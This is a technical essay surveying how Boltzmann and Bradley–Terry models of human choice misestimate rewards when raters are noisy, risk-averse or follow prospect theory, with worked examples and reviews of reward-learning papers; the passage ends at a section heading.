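The remaining problem does not require any lotteries in the data, or any unusual attitude to risk. Suppose raters compare three finished results, a, b and c. They prefer b to a 73% of the time and c to b 62% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model converts each percentage into a gap in reward by taking ln(k / (1 − k)) again, with β set to 1:

- from a to b: ln(0.73 / 0.27) = 0.99
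- from b to c: ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49

If a has a reward of 0, then b has about 1 and c about 1.5. An even chance of a or c is worth 0.75 on average, so the agent prefers getting b for certain. It will be risk-averse, although nobody has expressed a view about risk.

The raters may want that, but the data would look the same if they didn't. Suppose a robot cleans a table that has one dark stain and one faint stain. Result a leaves both stains, b leaves only the faint one, and c leaves none. The owner cares equally about removing each stain, so the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the owner is indifferent between b and an even chance of a or c. But the faint stain is hard to see, so raters who compare b with c often pick the wrong one. The learner infers from these mistakes that removing the faint stain matters only half as much as removing the dark one.

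This makes the robot choose badly. Suppose a new cleaning method removes both stains 60% of the time and neither stain the other 40%. To the owner it is worth 1.2 on average, more than the 1 they get from b. With the learned rewards it is worth about 0.9, so the robot keeps using the method that always leaves the faint stain. If the comparison between a and b had been the hard one, the learned rewards would have been about 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and the robot would have gambled too readily.

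The model makes this mistake because a choice probability depends on the reward gap divided by the noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) considers the case where noise varies between prompts, and notes that multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same factor leaves every probability unchanged. A learner that assumes the same noise everywhere must interpret any difference in difficulty as a difference in value.

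More careful raters would not solve this. If raters never made mistakes, the learner would know only how they rank the results, which is not enough for choosing between lotteries, as the umbrella example showed. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) points out that the learner has to infer the spacing between rewards from the raters' mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the learner can do this if the mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, but warns that many other kinds of noise do not carry the same information.

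There is also evidence that the spacing is wrong for language models. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two corrections to an answer, one that fixes an obvious spelling mistake and one that removes dangerous medical advice. Raters would prefer the corrected version nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the corrections as equally important. Unless raters also compare the two flawed answers with each other, an agent trained on these rewards would accept a 50% chance of giving dangerous advice to avoid a guaranteed spelling mistake.

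Whitfill and Slocum then had five people state how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. They trained one model on these amounts and another on the choices alone. The first predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error. The amounts were hypothetical, and part of the advantage came from training on the same kind of number that the model had to predict. Still, the gap should have been much smaller if choice percentages captured importance well. They also point out that most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, so the learner has to estimate a choice percentage such as 73% from similar pairs, which adds another source of error.

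Developers sometimes reshape the rewards themselves. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) observes that any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards also preserves the ranking of answers. It proposes one that flattens out at high rewards, partly to make it easier to combine several goals. If the reference reward is 0, the transformation turns the owner's true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 into −0.69, −0.31 and −0.13. An even chance of a or c is now worth −0.41, less than the −0.31 for b, so an agent that was indifferent between the two now prefers b. The paper reports better results with this method, but the transformation changes how the agent trades off good and bad outcomes without any new information about what people want.

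Asking people to choose between lotteries would let the learner infer how far apart outcomes are in value without relying on people's mistakes. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) finds that preferences are easier to identify when people decide under more uncertainty. But lotteries misled the learner in the crash example. It can confuse values with noise when outcomes are certain, and with risk attitudes when people choose between lotteries.

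### The assumption behind the word "error"

490 is an error only if the true penalty for the crash is 50 and the judge's curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting distort this true reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* explicitly makes the general assumption that people have a hidden reward function which shapes their choices, or at least that this is a reasonable way to model them, and it aims to keep the effects of bias out of the learned reward.

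The premise is open to dispute, because an observer cannot tell from choices alone whether they reflect a person's values or a distortion of them. *Human irrationality* (2021) models a loss-averse person by applying a function to each reward, and notes that this is equivalent to planning with a different reward. A person who values a crash at −50 and exaggerates losses can therefore behave exactly like someone who doesn't exaggerate losses but dislikes crashes more.

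How cautious the agent should be depends on which parts of the judge's behaviour count as distortions. For the two routes with a crash cost of 50, the highest acceptable crash risk is as follows:

| What counts as a distortion | Highest risk at which the agent should drive fast |
|---|---|
| Curvature, loss aversion and weighting | 8.3% |
| Weighting only | 4.4% |
| Nothing | 1.0% |

The agent that learned a cost of 490 also stops at 1.0%. If the agent should respect the judge's whole attitude to risk, this is the right decision, even though its estimate of the cost is wrong.

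It still goes wrong in the other example, where it accepts a sure cost of 30 to avoid a 50% chance of the crash. On all three readings in the table, it should take that risk. The agent that learned a cost of 60 also goes wrong, because it drives fast at a crash risk of 6.5% when all three readings imply that it should slow down. A single number for the cost of a crash cannot reproduce an attitude that changes with the odds, whether or not that attitude is a mistake.

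## The case for keeping the Boltzmann model, and how it has been tested

A designer can accept everything in the crash example and still keep the Boltzmann model. Any model of human choice will be wrong about some people in some situations, and this one covers many kinds of feedback and needs little data. The practical question is whether its errors do more harm than those of a replacement would. Researchers have studied this with simulations, proofs and, less often, experiments with people.

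### One formula for many kinds of feedback

To apply the formula to a new kind of feedback, Jeon and colleagues need to know which options the person could have chosen and what each option means for the robot's behaviour. When someone pushes a robot arm aside, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and each push corresponds to the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position. Switching a robot off corresponds to the robot following its planned path up to that point and then staying still. Even an untrodden carpet is evidence, because the people who live there must have chosen to walk around it.

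Instructions can be modeled the same way. If someone asks a robot to stay out of the water, the robot could comply by never moving. But a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have asked for that, so a learner that considers the other possible instructions can infer that this isn't what the person meant.

Because the Boltzmann model gives every kind of feedback the same form, a learner can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities. It can use demonstrations from training, corrections from daily use and an emergency shutdown in one estimate, with a separate β for each. A replacement model would have to do the same to be as useful.

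The formula keeps its assumption about risk when it is applied this broadly. Jeon and colleagues treat an instruction to avoid the rug as a lottery over all the paths that avoid it, each equally likely, and assume that the person judges the instruction by the average reward of those paths. To rule out one terrible path, a cautious person might give a stricter instruction than the average justifies. The learner would then overestimate how bad that path is, much as it did with the crash.

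### Where the formula comes from

Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. They assume that the person's average reward falls short of the best option's reward by ε. Many patterns of choice have this shortfall. The principle of maximum entropy is to pick the most spread-out of these, because any other would build in further assumptions about the person.

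Written out, the task is to maximise

−Σ P(X) ln P(X)

subject to Σ P(X)·r(X) = r_max − ε and Σ P(X) = 1

where P(X) is the probability of option X, r(X) is its reward and r_max is the reward of the best option. At the maximum, the following holds for every option:

−ln P(X) − 1 + β·r(X) + μ = 0

Here β and μ are constants that enforce the two conditions. Solving for P(X) gives a probability proportional to exp(β·r(X)), which is the Boltzmann model. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

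In the earlier choice between a sure $100 and the ticket with an average of $104, someone who averages $1 less than they would by always taking the ticket must take it 75% of the time, which gives a β of about 0.27. Someone who averages $2 less is choosing at random and has a β of zero. A cautious person who takes the sure $100 three times in four averages $3 less, so the derivation gives them a β of about −0.27, which ranks them below someone who chooses at random.

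The maximum-entropy derivation is a reason to keep the exponential, but not a reason to believe that people value lotteries by their average reward, because the same steps work for any quantity in place of the average. If people settle for a lottery whose CPT value is close to the best available, maximum entropy gives a probability proportional to exp(β × CPT value), which is the noisy version of CPT that Kwon and colleagues used. Researchers who model risk attitudes explicitly, such as Tung and colleagues, can therefore keep the exponential too.

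### Learning from little data

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* describes the Boltzmann model's practical advantage over imitation learning, which trains a flexible model to predict people's actions directly from recordings. Imitation learning needs a lot of data from the environment where the system will be used, and the trained model may not transfer to another. A Boltzmann learner with only a few unknown rewards can learn from far less data, and the rewards it learns tend to transfer better. If the rewards are already known, it can predict behaviour without any human data. The advantage depends on a simple reward function, because with a very flexible one the method becomes equivalent to imitation learning.

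The same paper describes a weakness of the standard Boltzmann model. Suppose someone walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the learner is given that the person only wants a short walk, the standard model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent. The paper keeps the exponential but applies it to policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation. Four trips by route A then make it likely that the person's policy is to take route A. In Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, this version predicted real players' actions far better than the standard model, and about as well as an imitation model that had much more data.

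It would also handle the person who always takes the sure $100 better, since it could learn to predict that choice. But it still starts from the assumption that policies with a higher average reward are more likely, so it would treat the habit as a consistent mistake and would have little basis for predicting caution about a very different lottery.

### Fitting β to the person

Ghosal and colleagues make the strongest empirical case for the model. They note that earlier studies usually set β to 1 or another fixed value for every kind of feedback, and they estimate β instead.

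In their simulations, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles to reach a corner. Each of the four colours carries a reward unknown to the learner. A simulated person first gives 20 pieces of feedback under four known sets of rewards, and the learner finds the β that best fits this feedback. It then infers the unknown rewards from five more pieces of feedback. The measure of success is regret, where 0 means that an agent acting on the inferred rewards does as well as possible and 1 means that it does no better than moving at random.

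Some of the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model but were very erratic. For these people, fitting β worked about as well as knowing its true value, and assuming a β of 1 worked much worse. Assuming that people were more erratic than they really were did little harm to the agent's performance.

The ticket shows why overestimating β is worse. Suppose someone takes the sure $100, and the true reward is the number of dollars. Under the correct rewards, this choice has a probability of 40% if β is 0.1, but only about two in a billion if β is 5. A learner that assumes a β of 5 therefore practically rules out the correct rewards after one choice. Assuming too low a β only means that the learner needs more data, so Ghosal and colleagues advise designers to err on the low side. Too low a β did make the learned rewards numerically less accurate, which they attribute to a constant shift in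 the rewards that need not affect behaviour. If the spacing between rewards changed as well, an agent that has to weigh lotteries could still choose badly.

The value of β also determines which feedback is worth asking for. Jeon and colleagues found demonstrations most useful at first and comparisons better for fine-tuning, but Ghosal and colleagues later found that this order depends on the person. An erratic person who can choose among all possible paths will often pick an uninformative one, so a well-chosen comparison between two paths can reveal more.

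#### Biased people

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people who were biased as well as noisy. Fitting β reduced regret for myopic people, who undervalue later rewards, and for people who judge a path by its best moment instead of its total. When people had both biases, fitting β reduced regret from 0.37 (with β set to 1) to 0.11, even though the learner had no information about what the biases were. A learner given the exact biases had a regret of 0.05, but the standard errors are around 0.1, too large to distinguish 0.05 from 0.11.

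The method failed with optimists and pessimists, who planned as if good or bad outcomes were more likely than they were. Fitting β gave no improvement, and regret grew with the strength of the bias. The best β for one set of rewards was often wrong for another. With extreme optimism or pessimism, no set of rewards came close to explaining the behaviour.

Of the biases in the study, pessimism is the closest to a risk attitude. A pessimist who exaggerates the chance of a crash behaves much like the judge who overweights a 1% risk. Ghosal and colleagues did not simulate loss aversion or probability weighting. Their evidence that β can compensate for systematic biases comes from people who misjudge time or attend only to the best moments. Their one test of distorted odds gave the opposite result.

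Their work does suggest another way to keep the model. A mistaken belief about the odds should not affect a comparison between two finished paths, because nothing about them is still uncertain. A learner could therefore ask for comparisons instead of demonstrations when such a bias seems likely. It would then have to infer the spacing between rewards from people's mistakes, which has its own problems, but it would avoid the distortions caused by lotteries.

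#### The user study

Seven people, aged 21 to 58, also tried the task. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five sets of rewards. They could see the rewards on the screen. The researchers made the demonstrations hard by advancing the game six steps a second and making the agent keep sliding in its last direction if the player did nothing. Comparisons had no time limit. To infer each set of rewards, the learner used the β that best fitted the person's feedback on the other four.

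This improved on a β of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not measurably for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The evidence was strongest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). But the 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values may overstate the evidence. The study also used time pressure to cause mistakes, and β describes such mistakes well. It did not test people who consistently dislike gambles, a preference that can push the fitted β to zero.

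### Simulating biases one at a time

Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* reports results that look much worse for the model. They start from the Bellman equation, a standard description of rational planning. It defines the value of a situation s as the highest average that any action offers, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the next situation:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

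Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′. The discount rate γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Chan and colleagues changed one part of the equation at a time to simulate eight kinds of people:

| Part of the equation | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Chooses by the Boltzmann formula |
| Probabilities | Overestimates their control over chance, or is too optimistic or pessimistic |
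| Rewards | Feels gains and losses unevenly ("prospect bias") |
| Adding up rewards | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
| Discounting | Gives too little weight to the future, in three different versions |

They placed these people in 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten situations and two actions. Each action could lead to either of two situations. Three situations each carried one of four possible rewards, giving 4³ = 64 reward settings. The learner watched up to 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so approximation error cannot explain any failure.

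Chan and colleagues scored the learner by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the final probability it gives to the true rewards. Lower is better. A learner that keeps all 64 settings equally likely scores ln 64, or 4.16. One that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong setting, and only 0.1% on the true one, scores 6.91.

When the learner assumed the Boltzmann model with a β of 10, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. In one grid world, for instance, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more.

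An exact model of the bias was often unnecessary. In many cases, the learner did much better assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength than it did with the Boltzmann model. It also did better when it assumed the wrong one of two kinds of short-sightedness, discounting the future heavily or looking only a fixed number of steps ahead.

Biases could even help a learner that knew about them. In a driving simulation with four possible reward settings, a driver who planned seven steps ahead did much the same thing whatever the rewards were, so the learner gained almost no information. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake only if speed mattered enough to them, and this difference in behaviour removed about half of the learner's uncertainty. In the random worlds, almost every type of bias, at some strength, made behaviour more informative than perfectly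 rational behaviour.

Prospect bias was the only bias that never made behaviour more informative. In this simulation, a gain of r feels like ln(1 + r) and a loss of r feels like −λ·ln(1 + r). This amounts to rational planning with different rewards, which may explain the result.

The simulated bias approximates CPT poorly. It distorts the reward at each step, whereas CPT applies to the outcomes of a whole lottery. Ten successive losses of 1 therefore total −6.9λ, while a single loss of 10 comes to only −2.4λ. The simulation also does not distort probabilities, and probability weighting contributed most to the error in the crash example. These simulations therefore do not test how well a Boltzmann learner would learn from people who follow CPT.

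### Why both results can hold

The two papers share an author, Anca Dragan, and a method for simulating biases, but one finds the Boltzmann model useful for learning from biased people and the other finds it worse than useless. A small example shows how both results are possible.

Suppose two options differ in reward by 1, and the learner starts out thinking each is equally likely to be better. It then sees one choice by a person who picks the better option 70% of the time. With β fixed at 10, the learner becomes almost certain that the chosen option is better. It is wrong 30% of the time, so its average log loss is 3.0, compared with 0.69 if it had ignored the choice. With β set to 0.85, which fits this person, the average log loss is 0.61. But an agent that acts on either estimate picks the same option, so the regret is identical.

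Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 and measured log loss, which penalises overconfidence without limit, while Ghosal and colleagues fitted β and measured regret. The fixed value may have been the kind of overestimate that Ghosal and colleagues warn about. Fitting β protects the learner because β can fall towards zero when people do not behave as the model predicts, and at zero the learner keeps its initial beliefs.

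With several choices, β affects regret too. At a high β, a correct choice adds little evidence, because the model already gave it a probability near 1. A large mistake still counts in full and can outweigh many correct choices. The simulated people also differed. Ghosal and colleagues' biased people made random errors as well, with a β of 1, while nearly all of Chan and colleagues' people always took the action that seemed best to them.

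The papers agree that modelling a bias correctly beats treating it as noise. Ghosal and colleagues often found a large gap between a fitted β and the exact model. A designer who knows nothing about the raters' biases should therefore fit β, and one who knows the type of bias has good reason to model it, even roughly.

### Which errors leave the reward usable

Simulations can cover only a few biases. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) look for a general answer. They assume unlimited data, so any remaining error must come from the model of the person or from a limit on what behaviour can reveal. They judge the learned reward by two standards. The looser one requires it to lead to the same best behaviour as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all possible behaviours in the environment the same way.

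By the looser standard, the Boltzmann model is fairly robust. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises the condition: the model finds the right best behaviour if the person takes optimal actions most often, regardless of how frequent their mistakes are or what form they take. Boltzmann noise meets this condition, but risk aversion can break it. If the true reward is the number of dollars, someone who usually takes the sure $100 usually chooses the worse option.

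*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model still tolerates a wrong β but no other kind of mistake.

This seems to contradict Ghosal and colleagues, who found that too high a β seriously harms reward learning. With unlimited data, a learner that assumes twice the true β will infer rewards half as large, which leaves their ranking unchanged. But Ghosal and colleagues' learner had only five pieces of feedback, and it could not rescale rewards because all its candidate reward functions had the same overall size. Rescaling also fails when a learner combines several kinds of feedback and has the wrong β for only some of them.

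In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate prove that a very wide class of models tolerates no error at all in the discount rate or in the probabilities with which actions lead to results. The crash example shows why small errors in the odds can matter. Suppose the learner knows neither the value of a safe arrival nor the value of a crash. At a crash risk of 1%, the fast route averages 9.4 if an arrival is worth 10 and a crash is worth -50, but also if they are worth 9.5 and -0.5. Both reward functions predict the same choices as long as the risk stays at 1%. At a risk of 10%, the averages are 4.0 and 8.5, and only the second still beats the slow route's 5.

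Here the learner can infer from the judge's choices only an average of the judge's values, weighted by the odds. A learner that is slightly wrong about the odds can therefore be very wrong about the values. Probability weighting creates a similar mismatch, because the judge acts as if the crash risk were about 4% while the learner assumes 1%.

These theorems rule out guarantees but do not show how often a learner will make serious errors. Myopia amounts to an error in the discount rate, and fitting β still helped when people were myopic.

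#### Whether better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether improving the model of the person also improves the learned reward. They measure the mismatch between predicted and actual choice probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree.

Their first result is that when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small divergence from the model can produce a squared error more than half as large as the largest possible. But the proof assumes a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the learner's data, which is unlikely in practice.

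The more hopeful result requires the choice probabilities to be strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where c is larger when choices respond more sharply to the reward. A better model of the person therefore tightens the limit on the error. In grid worlds and a game of landing a spacecraft, with both simulated and real human data, small divergences did not lead to large errors. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption.

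For rare accidents, the limit can be too loose to help. In the crash example with a β of 0.1, a Boltzmann model given the true cost of 50 predicts that the judge will take the fast route 61% of the time. The judge takes it 50% of the time, a divergence of only 0.024. But only 1% of trips end in a crash, so the choice probabilities hardly respond to its cost, and c is at most 0.00000024. The formula then allows the learner's estimate of the cost to be off by about 450 or more, and its actual error was 440. The judge may not satisfy the assumption exactly, but the calculation shows how a model can predict choices fairly well and still badly misjudge the cost of an accident.

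### Learning the bias from data

A learner could try to discover a bias instead of assuming one. Rohin Shah and colleagues attempted this in 2019 in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. In one version, as Schwarzer and colleagues describe it, Shah's team trained a neural network, whose structure resembles a planning algorithm, to predict simulated behaviour from known rewards. Given new behaviour, they then searched for the rewards that would lead the network to reproduce it.

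According to Chan and colleagues, the gain over assuming a Boltzmann model was very limited. Shah and colleagues attributed this to the network, which was more brittle than exact planning. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) call the results mixed. They want models that vary by person and context and change over time, but acknowledge that simple models persist because such models keep the learning problem tractable.

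Schwarzer and colleagues' own method, supervised reward inference, trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using many examples where both are known, so nobody has to specify a model of how people behave. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, its estimate approaches the best one that the behaviour allows. The people whose rewards it later infers must behave like those in the training data.

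On Shah and colleagues' grid-world benchmark, the new method matched or beat the version that learns from known rewards for every type of simulated person. It also worked in a robotics simulation where the demonstrator only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking the object up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards, while methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

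These results required far more data than fitting β. Ghosal and colleagues used 20 pieces of calibration feedback in their simulations. The robotics experiments normally used 1,280 tasks, with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations with known rewards per task. On the pick-and-place task with misleading demonstrations, the robot's progress fell from 78% to 2% when the data was cut to 80 tasks and 100 such situations per task. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the method's performance with real people is unknown.

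Both approaches also need behaviour for which somebody knows the true reward. In a simulation, the programmer sets it. With people, an experimenter can assign points, as in the cup-tower study, but some participants will still prefer the safe option. If the experimenter records the points as the true reward, the learner will treat this caution as an error, so the experimenter has decided that risk aversion is a distortion before the learner sees any data.

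## The case for modelling the distortions and removing them

Decision analysts had to deal with distorted choices long before AI researchers did. They ask a client to compare lotteries, work out the client's utilities from the answers and recommend the option with the highest expected utility. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, point out that this method uses expected utility both as a standard for good decisions and as a description of how the client answers. They keep expected utility as the standard but use prospect theory to describe the answers.

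Suppose a client says that a result is as good as an even chance of the best and the worst results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual calculation gives it a utility of 0.5. But someone with the 1992 median parameters gives the 50% chance of the best result a weight of 0.42, so the corrected utility is 0.42.

Analysts can also fix the result and ask which probability would make the lottery equally good. The two methods should give the same utilities, but their results differ systematically. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, the correction removed the differences. This is some of the best evidence for treating the distortions as measurement errors.

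### From choices to a corrected reward

Applied to reward learning, the idea has three steps:

1. Keep the exponential choice rule, but replace the expected reward of each option with its CPT value.
2. Fit the rewards, the CPT parameters and β together to the person's choices.
3. Set the CPT parameters aside and have the agent maximise expected reward.

Suppose the learner in the crash example already knows the judge's CPT parameters. When the judge chooses the slow and fast routes equally often, the learner solves for the crash loss that gives both routes the same CPT value. It gets 50, the true loss, whereas the Boltzmann learner got 490. When the judge is indifferent between a sure loss of 20.4 and a 50% chance of the crash, it gets 50 again, whereas the Boltzmann learner got 41. The same parameters correct both an overestimate and an underestimate, which no change to β could do.

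The learner usually does not know the parameters and cannot find them from one kind of question. An even split between the routes fits a judge who loses 50 in a crash and has a loss aversion of 2.25, but it also fits one who loses 93 and has a loss aversion of 1.3. A question that involves only losses can help, because loss aversion cancels out of it. If the learner knows the curvature and the weighting, it can infer from the sure loss of 20.4 that the judge loses 50 in a crash, and then use the route question to find the loss aversion of 2.25. Joint fitting estimates all the unknowns at once by searching for the combination that makes the observed choices most likely.

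### How well CPT predicts choices

Kwon and colleagues tested the first step. They gave their robots the rewards and the odds, and the robots fitted only the CPT parameters and β. The studies therefore show how well CPT predicts choices, but not whether it helps a learner recover unknown rewards.

In the yellow-light survey, the 30 participants had eight seconds to answer some questions and no time limit on others. Some questions gave no probability of a red light, some stated it, and others described what had happened to earlier cars, for example that the light turned red for 19 of the 380 that accelerated. The chance of a red light was either 5% or 95%, and most people chose to stop in every version.

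Kwon and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the actual and predicted shares of people who stopped, and reported its logarithm, so lower scores are better. CPT averaged −5.7 and the Boltzmann model −3.3, which correspond to divergences of about 0.003 and 0.037. A model that predicted an even split would do about as well as CPT if 54% of people actually stopped, and about as well as the Boltzmann model if 64% did.

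All of the advantage came from the questions with a 5% risk. There, the fitted CPT model exaggerated both the chance of a red light and the loss from running it. At 95%, where most people made the better choice, the two models did equally well. The participants seem to have understood the task, since they made few mistakes when the expected rewards were far apart.

The online version of the cup-stacking task had 50 participants, who chose between the sure 20 points and the gamble on 105 after watching five videos of each tower. The stable tower stood in all five videos and the unstable one in only one. CPT scored −8.7 and the Boltzmann model −1.3. Stanford AI Lab reports that 84% chose the stable tower in preliminary studies. If the share was similar online, the Boltzmann model did no better than predicting an even split, which would have scored about −1.4.

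Ten other people then built towers with a real robot arm, which predicted which cup its partner would pick up and reached for a different one. Most people built the stable tower, as the robot predicted when it used CPT. With the Boltzmann model, it predicted the unstable tower and often got in their way. Pairs finished faster with CPT, and the arm travelled a shorter distance because it changed course less often (p < 0.05 for both). Participants also felt that they worked more efficiently with the CPT robot, though their preference for it was only marginally significant (p < 0.07).

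The laboratory result shows that predicting a partner's choice correctly is useful. It is weaker evidence for CPT, because a robot programmed to expect the stable tower every time would have had the same advantage. The robot also helped people build the tower they preferred, even though the other had the higher average score, so it did not try to remove the distortion.

### Why the fitted model succeeded

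CPT with the 1992 median parameters would have failed the cup test, because it assigns a higher value to the unstable tower. The good score came from fitting the parameters to the participants' choices.

Several changes to the standard calculation reverse its prediction:

| Assumption | Unstable tower | Stable tower |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 medians | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| No probability weighting | 12.0 | 14.0 |
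| People think the unstable tower stands 15% of the time | 13.6 | 14.0 |
| People treat the sure 20 points as already theirs | −8.0 | 0 |

A slightly curved value function is the only part of prospect theory needed to explain the second row. An expected-utility model with that curve and a β of 0.85 predicts that 84% of people choose the stable tower. The Boltzmann model in the study failed because its rewards were fixed at the number of points. The comparison therefore shows that people were not risk-neutral about points, but it cannot show that they weighted probabilities as CPT describes.

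The third row is plausible because participants learned the odds by watching or practising, which tends to make people underweight rare events. If that row is correct, the fitted parameters partly reflect a mistaken belief about the tower instead of an attitude to risk. The model's reference point, which Kwon and colleagues set at zero, would be wrong if the last row is correct.

These explanations fit the same data but require different corrections. A designer could add the missing information by asking participants how often they expect the tower to stand or by stating the odds.

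#### Overfitting

A model with many adjustable parameters can match a small set of choices for the wrong reasons, a problem called overfitting. Kwon and colleagues warn that their approach risks this when data are scarce. In the online cup study, each model had to match a single number, the share of people who chose the stable tower. The Boltzmann model had one adjustable parameter and CPT had six.

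Two versions of CPT both predict a share of 84%, so a designer cannot tell from the cup data which is right. In the first, α is 0.75, γ is 0.61 and β is 1.83. In the second, α is 0.88, β is 0.85 and there is no probability weighting. A 5% chance of 100 points is worth 6.7 points under the first version and 3.3 under the second. Since the lottery's average is 5 points, the first version describes a person who seeks long shots and the second describes a person who avoids them.

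Kwon and colleagues also simulated reckless drivers, who usually accelerated when the light was 95% likely to turn red. CPT could fit their behaviour too. This flexibility is useful to a designer who has enough data, but it means that a good fit alone is weak evidence for the model.

The reported significance levels do not resolve the problem. The online cup comparison has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 parameter sets the fitting algorithm drew, not the 50 participants. Its p-value of less than 0.001 therefore seems to measure the algorithm's consistency, not how confident we can be that other people would choose the same way.

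A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix is a better test. Seventeen people played two maze games in which they had a 95% chance of being in one maze and a 5% chance of being in another with different rewards. Kwon and colleagues fitted the models to each person's moves in one game and used them to predict that person's moves in the other. CPT predicted the new moves better (p < 0.05).

Choices in the mazes also fit prospect theory better than those in the cup task. Twelve of the 17 players gave up a sure 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, worth only 1.25 on average. Fifteen preferred a nearly certain 0.9 to an option with a higher average that offered 1.6 but carried a 5% risk of losing 10. Prospect theory with the 1992 median parameters predicts both majorities. It may work better here because 5% is well inside the range where people overweight probabilities, whereas the unstable tower's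 20% is close to the point where the model switches from risk-seeking to risk-averse. An agent's rare accidents are more like the maze choices than the cup task.

### Sequences of decisions

CPT describes a single choice between lotteries, but a demonstration usually has many actions, each affecting what can happen next. The designer has to decide what counts as a gain or a loss along the way. If the value function applies to each reward separately, ten small losses can count as far worse than one large loss of the same total, as happened in Chan and colleagues' simulations.

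Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to surprises instead. They let Q(s, a) stand for how good the person expects action a to be in situation s. After the action, the surprise is

y = r + d × (best Q in the next situation) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward just received and d discounts the future. A positive surprise feels like a gain and a negative one like a loss. The person's expectation settles at the level where the average of v(y) is zero.

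Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability and then the task ends. A person without loss aversion expects 5, because the possible gain and loss relative to 5 are equal. If losses count double, the expectation Q settles where 10 − Q = 2Q, and the person acts as if the gamble were worth about 3.3. This also lowers the value the person places on every earlier decision that might lead to the gamble.

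The learner infers the shape of the value function from observed actions. It starts with a guess at the parameters, computes the resulting expectations, and turns these into action probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. It then adjusts the parameters to make the observed actions more likely. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that the necessary gradients exist and give a way to compute them. The standard value function causes numerical problems because it is infinitely steep at the reference point, so they use a slightly smoothed version.

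They tested the method on simulated agents crossing a grid, where each move went in the intended direction 93% of the time. From 1,000 recorded paths, the learner reproduced the action probabilities of five types of agent, from risk-seeking to strongly loss-averse. With the smoothed function, the average error was about 1 point on a scale where 100 means no overlap. The error was about 5 points when the agent was cautious about gains and bold about losses but the learner assumed an exponential value function, which cannot represent both attitudes at once.

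*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017), a longer version of the paper, adds a ride-sharing example in which simulated passengers decide every three minutes whether to order a car now or wait for the price to fall. The prices and travel times came from real data for Washington, D.C., and the method again recovered the passengers' behaviour closely. In the grid world, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded paths, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

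The method does not yet do what the correction requires, because the learner is given the rewards and infers only how the agent responds to them. It also leaves out probability weighting, the main source of error in the crash example, except for lotteries with two possible results. The agents were all simulated, so nobody knows whether people's expectations change in this way.

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) provides evidence from people for a related approach, which replaces CPT with coherent risk measures. This family includes both the plain average and CVaR, the average over the worst cases. Ten people drove in a simulator, and about a minute of data from each was enough to distinguish very cautious drivers from nearly risk-neutral ones. The method predicted their driving better than a model based on expected value, especially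 when the danger was high. Coherent risk measures have no reference point and cannot describe someone who buys both lottery tickets and insurance, but they are easier to use for planning than CPT.

### Fitting the rewards as well

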